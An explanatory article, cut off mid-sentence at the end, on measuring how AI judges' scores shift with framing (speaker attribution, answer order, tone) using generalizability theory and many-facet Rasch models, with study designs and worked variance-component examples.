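# Measuring Framing Sensitivity in AI Judges with Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Models

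## What an AI judge does, and what a facet is

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that scores or compares pieces of text. Companies and researchers use AI judges to mark essays, grade chatbot answers and decide which of two AI systems did better on a task, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) called the practice "LLM-as-a-judge", which is now its usual name. The paper found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

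An AI judge's score depends on the text, the criterion, the model doing the judging, and chance. Sometimes it also depends on presentation, such as which of two answers comes first. Researchers in educational measurement, the field that studies exams and how people mark them, have worked on a very similar problem for decades. An exam board needs to know how much of a candidate's mark reflects the candidate and how much reflects the question, the examiner and the day. Two of the field's methods, generalizability theory and many-facet Rasch models, can help answer the same question about AI judges.

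### The judge's task

A judge receives a prompt containing instructions, one or more criteria, the text to assess (the response) and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, label, ranking or choice, often with an explanation. For measurement purposes, the judge is the model together with its prompt and settings. One setting, temperature, controls the randomness of the output, so the same model can be a noisier judge at a higher temperature.

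Essay marking is an example of scoring against a rubric. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. The exam's official rubric has five competencies, each worth 0 to 200 points in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. The judge received the rubric and an essay, and returned its scores in a compact machine-readable format. Twelve models each scored every essay three times.

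Choosing between two answers is a different job. One example from Zheng and colleagues starts with a question about what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. One chatbot kept repeating that the money supply would grow. The other described effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 saw both conversations, wrote a short comparison and picked the second chatbot. The standard prompt for such comparisons asks the judge to weigh qualities like helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the answers, and to finish with a code for A, B or a tie. (Asking a judge to ignore the order does not guarantee that it will.)

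According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise comparison is central to collecting preferences, while scoring one response at a time matters when the score itself must be meaningful, as in rubric-based grading and feedback to students.

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of judges into three groups: measuring how well a model performs, improving models, and building datasets. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists much the same uses, including supplying the reward signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own output. A lenient or erratic judge can therefore affect the next model as well as the evaluation of the current one. In an industry survey in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 52% of respondents used a judge to evaluate their AI agents, 74% had people check the results, and 39% did both. Those figures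 are a year old, so they may understate current use.

### From exam scoring to AI judging

Suppose an essay gets 6 out of 10. That score depends partly on the essay's quality and partly on how demanding the criterion was and how strict, or perhaps tired, the examiner was. Classical test theory, the older approach to exam statistics, treats the observed score as a true score plus a single error term. Generalizability theory splits the error into several terms, one for each source, as *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) explains.

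Thomas Eckes's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (Council of Europe, 2009) defines a facet as any part of the measurement situation, including the examinees, that may affect scores "in a systematic way". Generalizability theory usually uses the word only for the conditions of measurement. It calls the examinees the object of measurement, which means whatever the scores are meant to distinguish.

The exam setup carries over to AI judges with little more than a change of labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) treats the response as the examinee, the rubric as the test, and the judge as the scorer. A repeated call, which runs the same judge again on exactly the same input, can serve as the occasion.

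| Exam scoring | AI judging | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Response | The quality that the score should reflect |
| Item | Rubric criterion | High scores are harder to get on some criteria |
| Rater | Judge | Some judges are stricter |
| Occasion | Repeated call | Identical input can produce different scores |
| New facet | Speaker | The same words may score differently under another name |
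| New facet | Order | The first position may help or hurt |
| New facet | Tone | Polite or blunt wording may move the score |

The last three rows are forms of framing, which is how fixed content is presented to the judge. For example, a claim about tax law can be presented as a bare statement, as the user's opinion, or as the opinion of someone the user is arguing with. None of these affects whether the claim is true, so if the scores change, the judge has some framing sensitivity. Treating all three kinds of framing as facets of one design is still a proposal, since existing studies tend to vary only one or two at a time.

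The object of measurement can also change. A teacher wants to tell essays apart, so the object is the response. When a company is choosing between two chatbots, the object is the chatbot, and each response is only a sample of what it can do. For this reason, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats the AI system as the object and the questions put to it as a source of error. A judge's reliability therefore depends on what its scores are used for.

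A study has to vary a facet to measure how much it matters, so data from one judge with one prompt and one framing cannot show the effect of any of the three. Zhu demonstrates the problem by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, judge 210 short science answers. Each question had a ten-line checklist, and the model answered yes or no to each line. Zhu built the answers from known parts, so the correct verdicts were certain. On the 180 answers with usable output, a standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. The coefficient mostly describes the set of answers rather than the judge's reliability, since a perfect judge would get almost the same number.

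### What correlation misses

Severity is a judge's general tendency to give low scores to work of a given quality. Its opposite is leniency. It sounds easy to detect, but the most common check on AI judges is poor at detecting it. Researchers typically validate a judge by its correlation or agreement with human scores, as Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, point out. Here are invented scores for four responses:

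| Response | Judge A | Judge B | Judge A, new framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Mean | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Correlation with Judge A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Judge B gives every response one point less than Judge A, so the two never agree on a score. Their scores still correlate perfectly, because a correlation uses only each score's distance from that judge's own mean, and those distances are −2.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 for both judges. The one-point difference can still change which responses pass. With a pass mark of 6, Judge A passes three responses and Judge B passes two.

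The last column shows the reverse. A new framing adds two points to responses 1 and 2 and takes two points from responses 3 and 4. Judge A is no stricter on average, but it no longer ranks the responses in the same order. This is an interaction, which means the effect of one facet (the framing) depends on the level of another (the response). A study of framing has to check for both interactions and changes in severity, because averages don't show the first and correlations don't show the second.

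Human examiners show the severity pattern in real data. In the German-language exam that the Council of Europe chapter analyzes, Raters 13 and 03 marked the same 21 essays on a four-level scale. Their scores correlated at 0.66, which would seem reasonable on its own, but they gave the same level to only 24% of the essays. Rater 03 gave the higher level in all 16 disagreements.

AI judges can be much further apart. Sunkavalli's twelve judges look nearly interchangeable by their correlations with the human scores, which all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. But their average scores ranged from 30 points above the human reference to 189 points below it, a spread of 219 points on the 1,000-point scale. The human scores came from online essay-correction sites and are not a perfect standard, but the spread stays the same if the judges' own average replaces the human reference.

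On a second set of essays, in English, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the spread among the eleven judges was 15% to 33% of it. The spread tends to be wider with more raters, but in Sunkavalli's like-for-like comparison of standard deviations, the judges still differed 8 to 15 times as much as the humans. On the Brazilian essays, with a cutoff of 600, essays that the human reference passed but one of the most severe judges failed made up 56% of the total.

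### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether the same procedure would give the same score again, which depends on how much random error there is. Systematic error damages validity, which is whether the score reflects what it should. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from the social sciences and argue that research on AI judges has concentrated on reliability.

A judge can be very reliable and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) describes an extreme case, a judge that always picks answer A and so would be perfectly repeatable. It also reports milder cases among real models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B scored above 0.95 for consistency with themselves, yet both favored one position when the same pairs appeared in both orders. Repeating the call does not remove this bias. In Sunkavalli's data, nine of the twelve judges passed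 a conventional consistency threshold of 0.80 on a single call, and averaging several calls only made the same biased score steadier.

If a judge always receives responses in one framing, any distortion from that framing repeats on every call, so the scores look stable. If the framing varies, the same distortion makes the scores inconsistent, and a reliability study can measure that inconsistency. This seems to me the main reason to treat framing as a facet, although doing so doesn't reveal errors that are the same in every framing.

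Detecting those errors requires a gold label, a reference verdict that counts as correct. Zhu's constructed answers had gold labels, and the judge disagreed with them on 4.72% of the checklist lines. Nearly all of these errors were lenient, a pattern that repeating the judgments would not have revealed. The judge credited 10.4% of the points that were absent from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present.

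Most gold labels come from people, however, and people disagree. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) ask who sets the scale and whether a scale set by humans carries over to language models. Agreement with gold labels can also make a judge look better than it is, because some matches happen by luck. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 85% of the time on one popular benchmark, but scored 0.51 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck.

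### Where the two methods come from

Both methods are much older than AI judges. Lee Cronbach and colleagues (1972) gave the classic account of generalizability theory, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each facet. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to human and AI scoring of an American exam in Chinese. The many-facet Rasch model (Linacre, 1989) adds terms for further facets, such as the rater, to a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch that included only a person's ability and an item's difficulty.

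Rasch models express quality, difficulty and severity in one unit, the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Even odds are 0 logits, and a probability of 73% is about 1 logit. If an average judge is equally likely to give a response a 2 or a 3, a judge one logit more severe has about a 27% chance of giving it the 3, considering only those two scores.

Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) showed how adjusting for judges' severity can affect a candidate's result. They analyzed a certification exam for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen trained judges marked 287 candidates, with three judges for each candidate, and the judges' severity ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits. Two candidates had raw totals of 25 and 33, but after adjustment for the judges who marked them, their estimated abilities were nearly the same, at 0.43 and 0.41 logits respectively. With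 a pass mark of 30 on the raw totals, only the second candidate would have passed.

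## Designing a study that varies only the framing

Suppose a company uses an AI judge to score its chatbot's answers and suspects that the judge is more lenient when an answer is presented as somebody's opinion. To find out, the company needs scores for the same answers with and without that framing, keeping everything else constant. Old scores won't settle this, because the answers presented as opinions may have been better or worse to begin with.

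### Choosing what to measure

The company first has to choose its object of measurement. If it wants to compare individual responses, it needs many responses of varying quality, and each one should appear under every framing. Zhu outlines a simple study like this that crosses 210 responses with three wordings of the scoring instruction. With one judge and one call per combination, it requires 630 calls.

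To compare AI systems, the company has to give every system the same questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) using nine judges and three repeated calls.

Whether a study compares answers or chatbots determines which framing effects count as error. A framing that reorders one chatbot's answers without changing their average score is a problem when comparing answers. When comparing chatbots, the bigger concern is a framing that raises one chatbot's scores more than another's.

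### Framing in the instructions and in the response

The evaluator writes the judge's instructions and arranges the material, and so can change the tone of the request, the order of two answers or the name above an answer without changing the answer itself. Other framing is part of the answer, such as frequent apologies or a confident tone. Confident answers might score higher because the judge favors confidence or because they are more often right. Comparing naturally confident answers with naturally hesitant ones cannot separate these two explanations, a problem called confounding.

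Rewriting each response is one way around this. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software that changes a response's layout, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter while trying to preserve the content. The software also produces versions that clearly break the rubric and should get a different verdict. These serve as a control, because a judge that gave every response the same score would otherwise look perfectly stable.

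Reviewers can accept, edit or reject each rewrite. They accepted the rewrites for three of the four benchmarks without changes, although each of those samples had only ten originals. In the fourth benchmark, which used records of AI agents at work, reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 records that the software had tried to make worse.

Rewrites can also make unintended changes. *RATE* (2024) studied reward models, which score responses during AI training, and used a language model to change one attribute of a response, such as its sentiment. A second rewrite that reversed the sentiment did not restore the original distribution of scores, which showed that the rewriting had altered other features, such as grammar or tone. A first study is therefore easier to interpret if it varies only framing that the evaluator controls.

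### Writing matched variants

Matched variants are versions of a prompt that differ in framing but share the same task, rubric and answer format. The easiest way to keep the rubric and format the same is to change only the words around them. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) did this for judges that rate how well a passage answers a search query, using a rubric and output format that were byte-for-byte identical across variants.

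Even so, one of Zhang and Li's rude wordings was "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations." This also tells the judge not to explain, and a judge may score differently when it doesn't write out its reasons. Zhang and Li acknowledge that their study therefore does not fully isolate tone. A cleaner rude version would insult the judge without asking for anything new, such as "Score this passage. Even you should manage that."

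Here are some other variants that would cause trouble (the wordings are invented):

| Variant | Intended framing | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Tell me how bad this answer is." | Blunt tone | It hints at a low score |
| "Please take great care in scoring this answer." | Polite tone | It asks for more effort |
| "Dr. Lee, a tax lawyer, says the following." | Named speaker | It adds a claim of expertise |

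To vary whether a claim is attributed to a speaker, *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) presented the same content with either "Is this statement correct?" or "Is this speaker correct?" The versions can be matched more closely when only the source changes. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) kept the same six lines giving an answer and changed one clause before them, which named a person, a database, an expert or a retrieved reference. It also matched the versions for length in tokens, the chunks of text that a model processes. One version named an unrelated random string as the source, which helps show how much of an effect occurs without a believable source.

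The same work also varied the number of speakers separately from the number of times the claim appeared. When six people agree, the claim appears six times, so without this control researchers could mistake the effect of repetition for the effect of a crowd.

### Checking that the meaning is the same

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) compared original judge prompts with four rewordings of each. Three language models rated the prompts as about 80% similar on average. The average similarity of the prompts' sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, was 0.93 out of 1, while their word overlap was only 0.38. People who rated whether each pair of prompts required the same evaluation task gave an average of 76 out of 100.

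The question put to people seems the most useful of these because it is directly about the task. But a score of 76 leaves some doubt. In one pair, the criterion was "understandable" in the first prompt and "clear and easy to comprehend" in the second. A response can be understandable without being easy to understand, so the second criterion may be stricter. Embedding similarity also did not predict whether judges would agree across two wordings (the correlation was −0.11 and not statistically significant). A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a pair is safe to use.

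Automatic checks can miss a lot. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) reworded instructions for robots and kept only versions that passed both a language-model judge and an embedding threshold. One author then read the 240 paraphrases used in the tests and judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. This was only one person's judgment, and on the pairs that author considered equivalent, the measured harm from rewording stayed within its original margins of error. But a researcher can't know in advance that bad variants will be harmless.

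Stricter filtering appears to help. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) kept a paraphrase only when every judge model agreed it was equivalent, and also filtered by whether one text logically follows from the other. Human annotators checked about 1,250 of the surviving pairs, and agreement was above 92% on all four datasets. The datasets were mostly math problems and factual questions, which may be easier to reword safely than a scoring rubric.

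Having people do the judging task with the different wordings also helps. If their scores shift too, the wording may have changed the task. Subasic and colleagues hired ten annotators for this purpose, and their scores matched 78% of the time on average. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences between people, so such a study also needs repeated human scores under one wording.

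### Crossed and nested designs

Two facets are crossed when every level of one appears with every level of the other. If three judges all score the same responses under blunt, neutral and polite prompts, judge and tone are crossed. If one judge gets only the blunt prompts, another only the neutral ones and the third only the polite ones, the judges are nested in tone. A low average from the judge with the blunt prompts could then come from the bluntness or from that judge's severity.

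Huebner, Skar and Huang's *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* gives a fully crossed example from Norwegian primary schools. Two raters each scored all 419 pupils' texts on all eight rating scales, producing 6,704 ratings.

Sometimes nesting is unavoidable. A polite sentence can't also be a blunt one, so paraphrases have to be nested within tone, but you can still show every judge all of them.

Nesting merges some of the variance components, the parts of the variance in scores that come from each facet or interaction. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) illustrates this with an invented writing exam that has several essay questions and raters. When every rater marks every essay, the interaction between writers and raters has a variance of 0.04, and the three-way interaction among writers, questions and raters, combined with leftover error, has a variance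 of 0.12. If each question has its own raters, these two components merge into one of 0.16, and no later analysis of those data can separate them.

However, someone with the crossed results can simply add 0.04 and 0.12 to predict how the nested exam would perform. This is a good reason to cross as much as possible in the study, even if the company will later use a cheaper arrangement.

### Fixed and random facets

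A facet is fixed when the study includes all the levels that its conclusions will cover, and random when the levels are a sample from a larger set. A tone facet with the levels blunt, neutral and polite is usually fixed, because the researcher is interested in those three tones specifically. The researcher can then estimate that the blunt tone lowers scores by, for example, 0.4 points compared with the neutral one, but can't extend the results to other tones, such as sarcasm.

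A polite request, however, can be worded in countless ways, so three polite paraphrases are a random sample nested in the polite tone. The researcher can use them to estimate how much scores vary between polite wordings, including untested ones, though three are too few for a precise estimate. With only one paraphrase per tone, the researcher couldn't tell an effect of politeness from a quirk of one sentence. Zhang and Li used three per tone and found that one very polite wording affected a judge quite differently from the other two.

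In practice, prompts treated as a random sample are often less random than the term implies. If one language model writes all the paraphrases, they may share its style and vary less than prompts that people would write. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats three types of prompt (a basic one, one that asks for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitates document retrieval) as a sample from a wider universe of common strategies. Three well-known strategies seem like weak evidence for conclusions about prompts in general.

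Whether to treat a facet as fixed or random can depend on what the scores are meant to describe. Huebner and colleagues note that their eight rating scales could be fixed if the scores describe writing in mother-tongue lessons, but look more like a sample if the scores describe writing in general. Similarly, a company that will only ever use three particular models as AI judges can treat them as fixed, but a researcher who wants to generalize to other models has to treat them as random.

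Treating questions or prompts as fixed rather than random can change the reported reliability a lot without changing any data. With three questions and two raters, Brennan's exam has a generalizability coefficient (the reliability of the ranking, from 0 to 1) of 0.74 if the questions are treated as random and 0.88 if they are treated as fixed. The coefficients differ because some writers do better on certain questions. This variation counts as error if the questions could have been different, but as part of what the exam measures if they are fixed. Similarly, a team that treats its one judge prompt as fixed will tend to report higher reliability, but the figure applies only to that prompt.

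### Why repeated calls are needed

If verdicts differ between two framings 10% of the time, the framing may have an effect, or the judge's verdicts may vary about that often even when the input is identical. Repeating each call with exactly the same input measures this baseline variation.

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, October 2026) tested gain and loss framing by asking language models for advice on decisions such as whether to invest in a friend's startup. The gain version might give a 60% chance of a positive outcome, and the loss version a 40% chance of no positive outcome. The wordings in the main benchmark came from fixed templates, and two annotators reviewed all 240 scenarios to check that the two versions of each gave the same facts and added no other emotional cues.

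For the repeated calls, the researchers rewrote 32 scenarios in a more conversational style and ran every version three times on each of three models. Responses to the same framing disagreed in 7.12% of comparisons, while responses to opposite framings disagreed in 34.32%, so chance accounts for only a small part of the disagreement between framings. When the prompt gave both probabilities together, disagreement fell to 6.68%, roughly the rate for repeated runs of the same framing.

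This study tested decision advice, so the 34% figure does not estimate how often an AI judge would change its verdict, but the same design would work for a judge. The study also shows how much the answer format can matter. In the main benchmark, which covered seven models, 98.1% of the changes moved into or out of the "uncertain" category. Direct switches between yes and no occurred in only 0.63% of the groups, so a study that counted only those switches would have found almost no framing effect.

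Repeating the same prompt does not, on its own, measure sensitivity to framing. In an early pilot by Zhu, a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times. A reliability coefficient based on those runs would be a perfect 1.000, but a different wording could still have changed the scores substantially.

Perfect agreement across repeats can also result from a technical fault. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the service that passed requests to the models was storing old replies, so 99.8% of the repeats were initially exact copies. Logged response identifiers revealed the problem.

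The repeats should use the judge's normal settings. Subasic and colleagues ran identical prompts five times at a temperature close to zero and got a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89. At a temperature of 0.7 it was 0.39.

### One full design

The proposed design below varies speaker, order and tone in one study. It uses 200 responses to factual questions. The judge sees each response beside a companion answer, which stays the same throughout, and rates only the response for correctness from 1 to 10. The response appears either as a bare statement or attributed to a speaker, and either before or after its companion.

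| Part of the design | Levels | Arrangement | Fixed or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 200 | Crossed with every facet below except repeated call | Object of measurement, a random sample |
| Speaker | 2 | Crossed | Fixed |
| Order | 2 | Crossed | Fixed |
| Tone | 3 | Crossed | Fixed |
| Paraphrase | 3 per tone | Nested in tone, crossed with the rest | Random |
| Judge | 3 | Crossed | Depends on the intended claim |
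| Repeated call | 2 | Nested in each combination | Random |

Two speaker framings, two orders, three tones and three paraphrases per tone make 36 presentations of each response. Running each presentation twice on each of three judges takes 216 calls per response and 43,200 calls in total. That number is large but realistic. One experiment in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) used 66,560 calls to test two judges on 40 items with 48 prompts, both answer orders and four repeats, at two temperatures.

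Each call should start a fresh conversation, so that the judge's context never includes another version of the same response. Timing also matters, because if all the blunt prompts ran on Monday and all the polite ones on Tuesday, a change to the model overnight would look like an effect of tone. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) describes an initial study that used a fixed schedule and so could not rule out drift over time or carryover from one call to the next. The follow-up study balanced the order of calls to address both.

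The results go into a table with one row per call. These four rows are invented:

| Response | Speaker | Order | Tone | Paraphrase | Judge | Call | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | Statement | First | Blunt | B2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 17 | Statement | First | Blunt | B2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 17 | Speaker | First | Blunt | B2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 17 | Speaker | First | Blunt | B2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Adding a speaker raises the average from 6 to 7.5, while identical calls differ by one point at most. Four scores can't establish much, but the full table allows the same comparison across all 200 responses. Each of the nine paraphrases should have its own label, such as B1 to B3 for the blunt ones. If each tone reuses the labels 1 to 3, software may treat blunt paraphrase 1 and polite paraphrase 1 as the same paraphrase.

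Failed calls should stay in the dataset as rows with a blank score. If blunt prompts produce more unusable replies than polite ones, deleting those rows would hide an effect of tone and could distort the averages of the remaining scores.

### What a smaller design gives up

A team can cut the number of calls considerably, but most of the savings come at a price:

| Design | Calls | What the data can no longer separate |
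|---|---|---|
| Full design | 43,200 | – |
| Second call for only 40 responses | 25,920 | Nothing, if chance is similar for the other 160 |
| No second call | 21,600 | The highest-order interaction and chance |
| Two of the four speaker and order combinations per response | 21,600 | Each response's reaction to speaker and its reaction to order |
| One change at a time from a neutral baseline | 18,000 | Speaker, order and tone effects in combination |
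| One paraphrase per tone | 14,400 | Tone and the wording of one sentence |
| A different paraphrase of each tone for each judge | 14,400 | Judge and paraphrase |

Repeating only some of the calls seems like the best option, since it saves 40% and still measures chance variation. Larger studies often drop the repeats altogether. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) collected 14,400 automated essay scores from 300 writers, two tasks and 24 versions of the scoring system. It had only one score for each combination, so it could not separate the interaction of all its facets from random error.

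In the design with two combinations per response, half the responses would appear as a statement in first place and as a speaker's words in second place, and the other half would have the positions reversed. Across all 200 responses, each speaker framing appears equally often in each position, so the average effects of speaker and order can be estimated separately. But for any single response, speaker and position always change together. If response 17 gains two points, there is no way to tell which change was responsible. Rankings change when individual responses react differently, so this design is a poor choice when the response is the object of measurement. It also mixes any interaction between speaker and order with differences between the two halves of the sample.

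Changing one thing at a time would miss an effect of adding a speaker that appears only when the response comes second, because the study never tests that combination.

A pilot can help a team decide which of these losses it can accept. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends choosing judges by running a small crossed pilot with a broad set of models, and the same approach would suit framing. With 20 responses, the full design takes 4,320 calls. The estimates would be rough, but they could show whether an interaction is large enough that the main study must keep it separate.

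## Generalizability theory and the variance that framing adds

Generalizability theory analyzes the scores from a crossed study in two steps. A G study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a D study uses those estimates to predict how reliable a planned scoring procedure would be.

This first example has one judge and one framing facet, because a design with speaker, order and tone would have too many terms. The judge scores each of 200 responses from 1 to 5, three times under each of four framings, which takes 2,400 calls. The four framings are a random sample of the possible ways to present a response to the judge. All the numbers are invented.

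### The model for one score

score = mean + response + framing + response-by-framing + residual

The mean is the average over all the responses and framings that the study represents. The other terms are distances from it:

- The response term is how far a response's own average, taken over all framings, lies above or below the mean.
- The framing term is how far a framing moves the average of all responses. It is a change in the judge's severity.
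- The response-by-framing term is whatever a framing does to one response beyond what it does to responses in general.
- The residual is what changes from one identical call to the next.

Suppose the mean score is 3.0 and a response is 0.8 better than average. A blunt framing lowers scores by 0.2 on average but suits this response, which gains 0.5. Random error lowers the score by 0.1 on this call. The score is 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.0.

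The mean plus the response term is the universe score (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*). It is the average score a response would get over every framing and an unlimited number of calls. It replaces the true score of classical test theory, but it includes any bias that is the same under every framing.

The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

σ²(score) = σ²(r) + σ²(f) + σ²(rf) + σ²(e)

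Here r stands for response, f for framing, rf for their interaction and e for the residual.

### From mean squares to components

Analysis of variance summarizes the 2,400 scores in four mean squares. Lecture notes from Purdue University give the expected value of each one for this kind of design, with two crossed random factors and repeated observations:

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected mean square | Component |
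|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 199 | 7.75 | σ²(e) + 3σ²(rf) + 12σ²(r) | 0.60 |
| Framing | 3 | 30.55 | σ²(e) + 3σ²(rf) + 600σ²(f) | 0.05 |
| Response × framing | 597 | 0.55 | σ²(e) + 3σ²(rf) | 0.15 |
| Residual | 1,600 | 0.10 | σ²(e) | 0.10 |

The first row shows how these expressions are derived. Each response has 12 scores, three from each of four framings. Averaging them leaves the response variance intact, but divides the interaction variance by four, the number of framings, and the residual variance by 12, the number of scores. The expected variance of the 200 response averages is therefore σ²(r) + σ²(rf)/4 + σ²(e)/12. Multiplying this by 12, the number of scores in each average, gives the expected mean square in the table. The framing effects drop out because every response is scored under the same four framings.

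The components then follow from the bottom of the table upward:

- σ²(e) = 0.10
- σ²(rf) = (0.55 − 0.10) / 3 = 0.15
- σ²(r) = (7.75 − 0.55) / 12 = 0.60
- σ²(f) = (30.55 − 0.55) / 600 = 0.05

Framing has by far the largest mean square but the smallest variance component. Its mean square is large because each framing average contains 600 scores, so even a small shift stands out from the noise. A significance test would give an F ratio of about 56, which is strong evidence that framing affects scores, yet the framing term accounts for only 6% of the variance in single scores.

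Taking the square root of each variance component expresses it in points on the scale. A typical framing moves the average score by about 0.22 points. It also moves each response's score by about another 0.39 points, up for some responses and down for others. A study that compared only the average score under each framing would detect the 0.22-point shift but not these additional changes to individual responses.

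### Two coefficients for two uses

Relative error is the relevant error when scores are used only to rank responses. If all the responses share a framing, a change in severity shifts their scores equally without changing the ranking, so relative error contains only the interaction and the residual. If the values of the scores also need to be accurate, the relevant error is absolute error, which includes the framing term too.

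A D study works out both errors for a procedure that averages over n(f) framings, with n(c) calls at each:

relative error variance = σ²(rf)/n(f) + σ²(e)/[n(f) × n(c)]

absolute error variance = σ²(f)/n(f) + relative error variance

Each coefficient is the response variance as a share of itself plus the error:

Eρ² = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + relative error variance]

Φ = σ²(r) / [σ²(r) + absolute error variance]

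With one framing and one call, the relative error variance is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 and the absolute error variance is 0.30. The generalizability coefficient, Eρ², is therefore 0.60/0.85 = 0.71, and the dependability coefficient, Φ, is 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. Eρ² is roughly the expected correlation between two runs of the whole procedure, each with its own randomly chosen framing.

The square root of the absolute error variance is a standard error in points, here 0.55. Brennan uses this to put a 68% interval around a score, "with the usual caveats". A response that scores 4 would have a universe score between about 3.45 and 4.55, a wide range on a five-point scale.

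### More calls or more framings

The formulas give the reliability of procedures that nobody has run yet:

| Framings | Calls per framing | Total calls per response | Eρ² | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

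Repeating calls at one framing cannot raise Φ above 0.75, because repetition averages out only the residual. The framing's general shift and its particular effect on each response are the same on every call. Even with the residual gone, the absolute error variance is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so Φ is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. Two calls at two different framings give a higher Φ.

For a fixed number of calls, the residual part of the error is the same however a team divides the calls among framings. Four calls leave a residual variance of 0.10/4 = 0.025 whether they use one framing or four. Using four framings also divides the other two variance components by four. Spreading the calls over more framings therefore never increases the expected error, provided that the framings come from the same population and each is a legitimate way of asking for the score.

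The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard way to predict how reliability grows with exam length, misses this difference because it assumes that every new observation averages out every kind of error. Starting from 0.71, it predicts 0.91 for four observations. That is correct for four framings but much too high for four calls at one framing, where Eρ² is 0.77.

Brennan shows the same thing with real scores from a California science assessment, in which students did hands-on tasks such as testing lake water. Students ranked very differently from task to task, while raters mostly agreed. Five tasks with three raters gave a Φ of 0.70 from 15 scores per student, whereas ten tasks with one rater would give 0.80 from 10 scores.

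Zhu simulated an extreme case in which an AI judge always gives the same score to the same wording. Repeated calls would look perfectly reliable, as they did in Zhu's pilot, but Φ averaged 0.865 across different wordings of the scoring instruction. Real judges have some residual variance, but *Hidden Measurement Error* reports that further replications mattered much less than the choice of judge in its applications.

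The D study table also helps a team report the Φ for the design it deploys. A team that averages over four framings and three calls in its validation study could correctly report a Φ of 0.91. If it then deploys the judge with one framing and one call to save money, the Φ that applies is 0.67. The drop was larger in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, where Φ was 0.76 for essay scores averaged over all 24 versions of the scoring system but was projected to be 0.43 for a single version. The projection is conservative because it counts the whole residual as error.

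### When a general shift counts as error

Whether the framing term of 0.05 is a problem depends on how the scores are collected and used. If the judge sees every response in the same framing, the shift is a constant. It does not affect the ranking, and the team can subtract it if they know its size.

The example study could measure the shift precisely, because with 200 responses under every framing, the difference between two framings' averages has a standard error of about 0.04 points. Subtracting the shift raises Φ from 0.67 to nearly 0.71, the value of Eρ². It can't raise Φ further, because the interaction differs from response to response and no single correction would remove it.

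If framings vary from one response to the next, the shift adds error even to rankings. For example, a judge might receive some of a company's chatbot answers as bare statements and others as quotations from a user. An answer can then outrank a better one merely because the judge scores its framing more leniently. Brennan describes an equivalent problem in exams where each candidate answers a different question, so question difficulty adds to the ranking error. Here the relative error variance rises from 0.25 to 0.30, so Eρ² falls to 0.67. A team that records each response's framing can remove this error by subtracting that framing's average shift.

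The shift does the most damage to an average over many responses, such as a chatbot's overall score on a benchmark. If all 200 responses use one randomly chosen framing, the variance of their average is:

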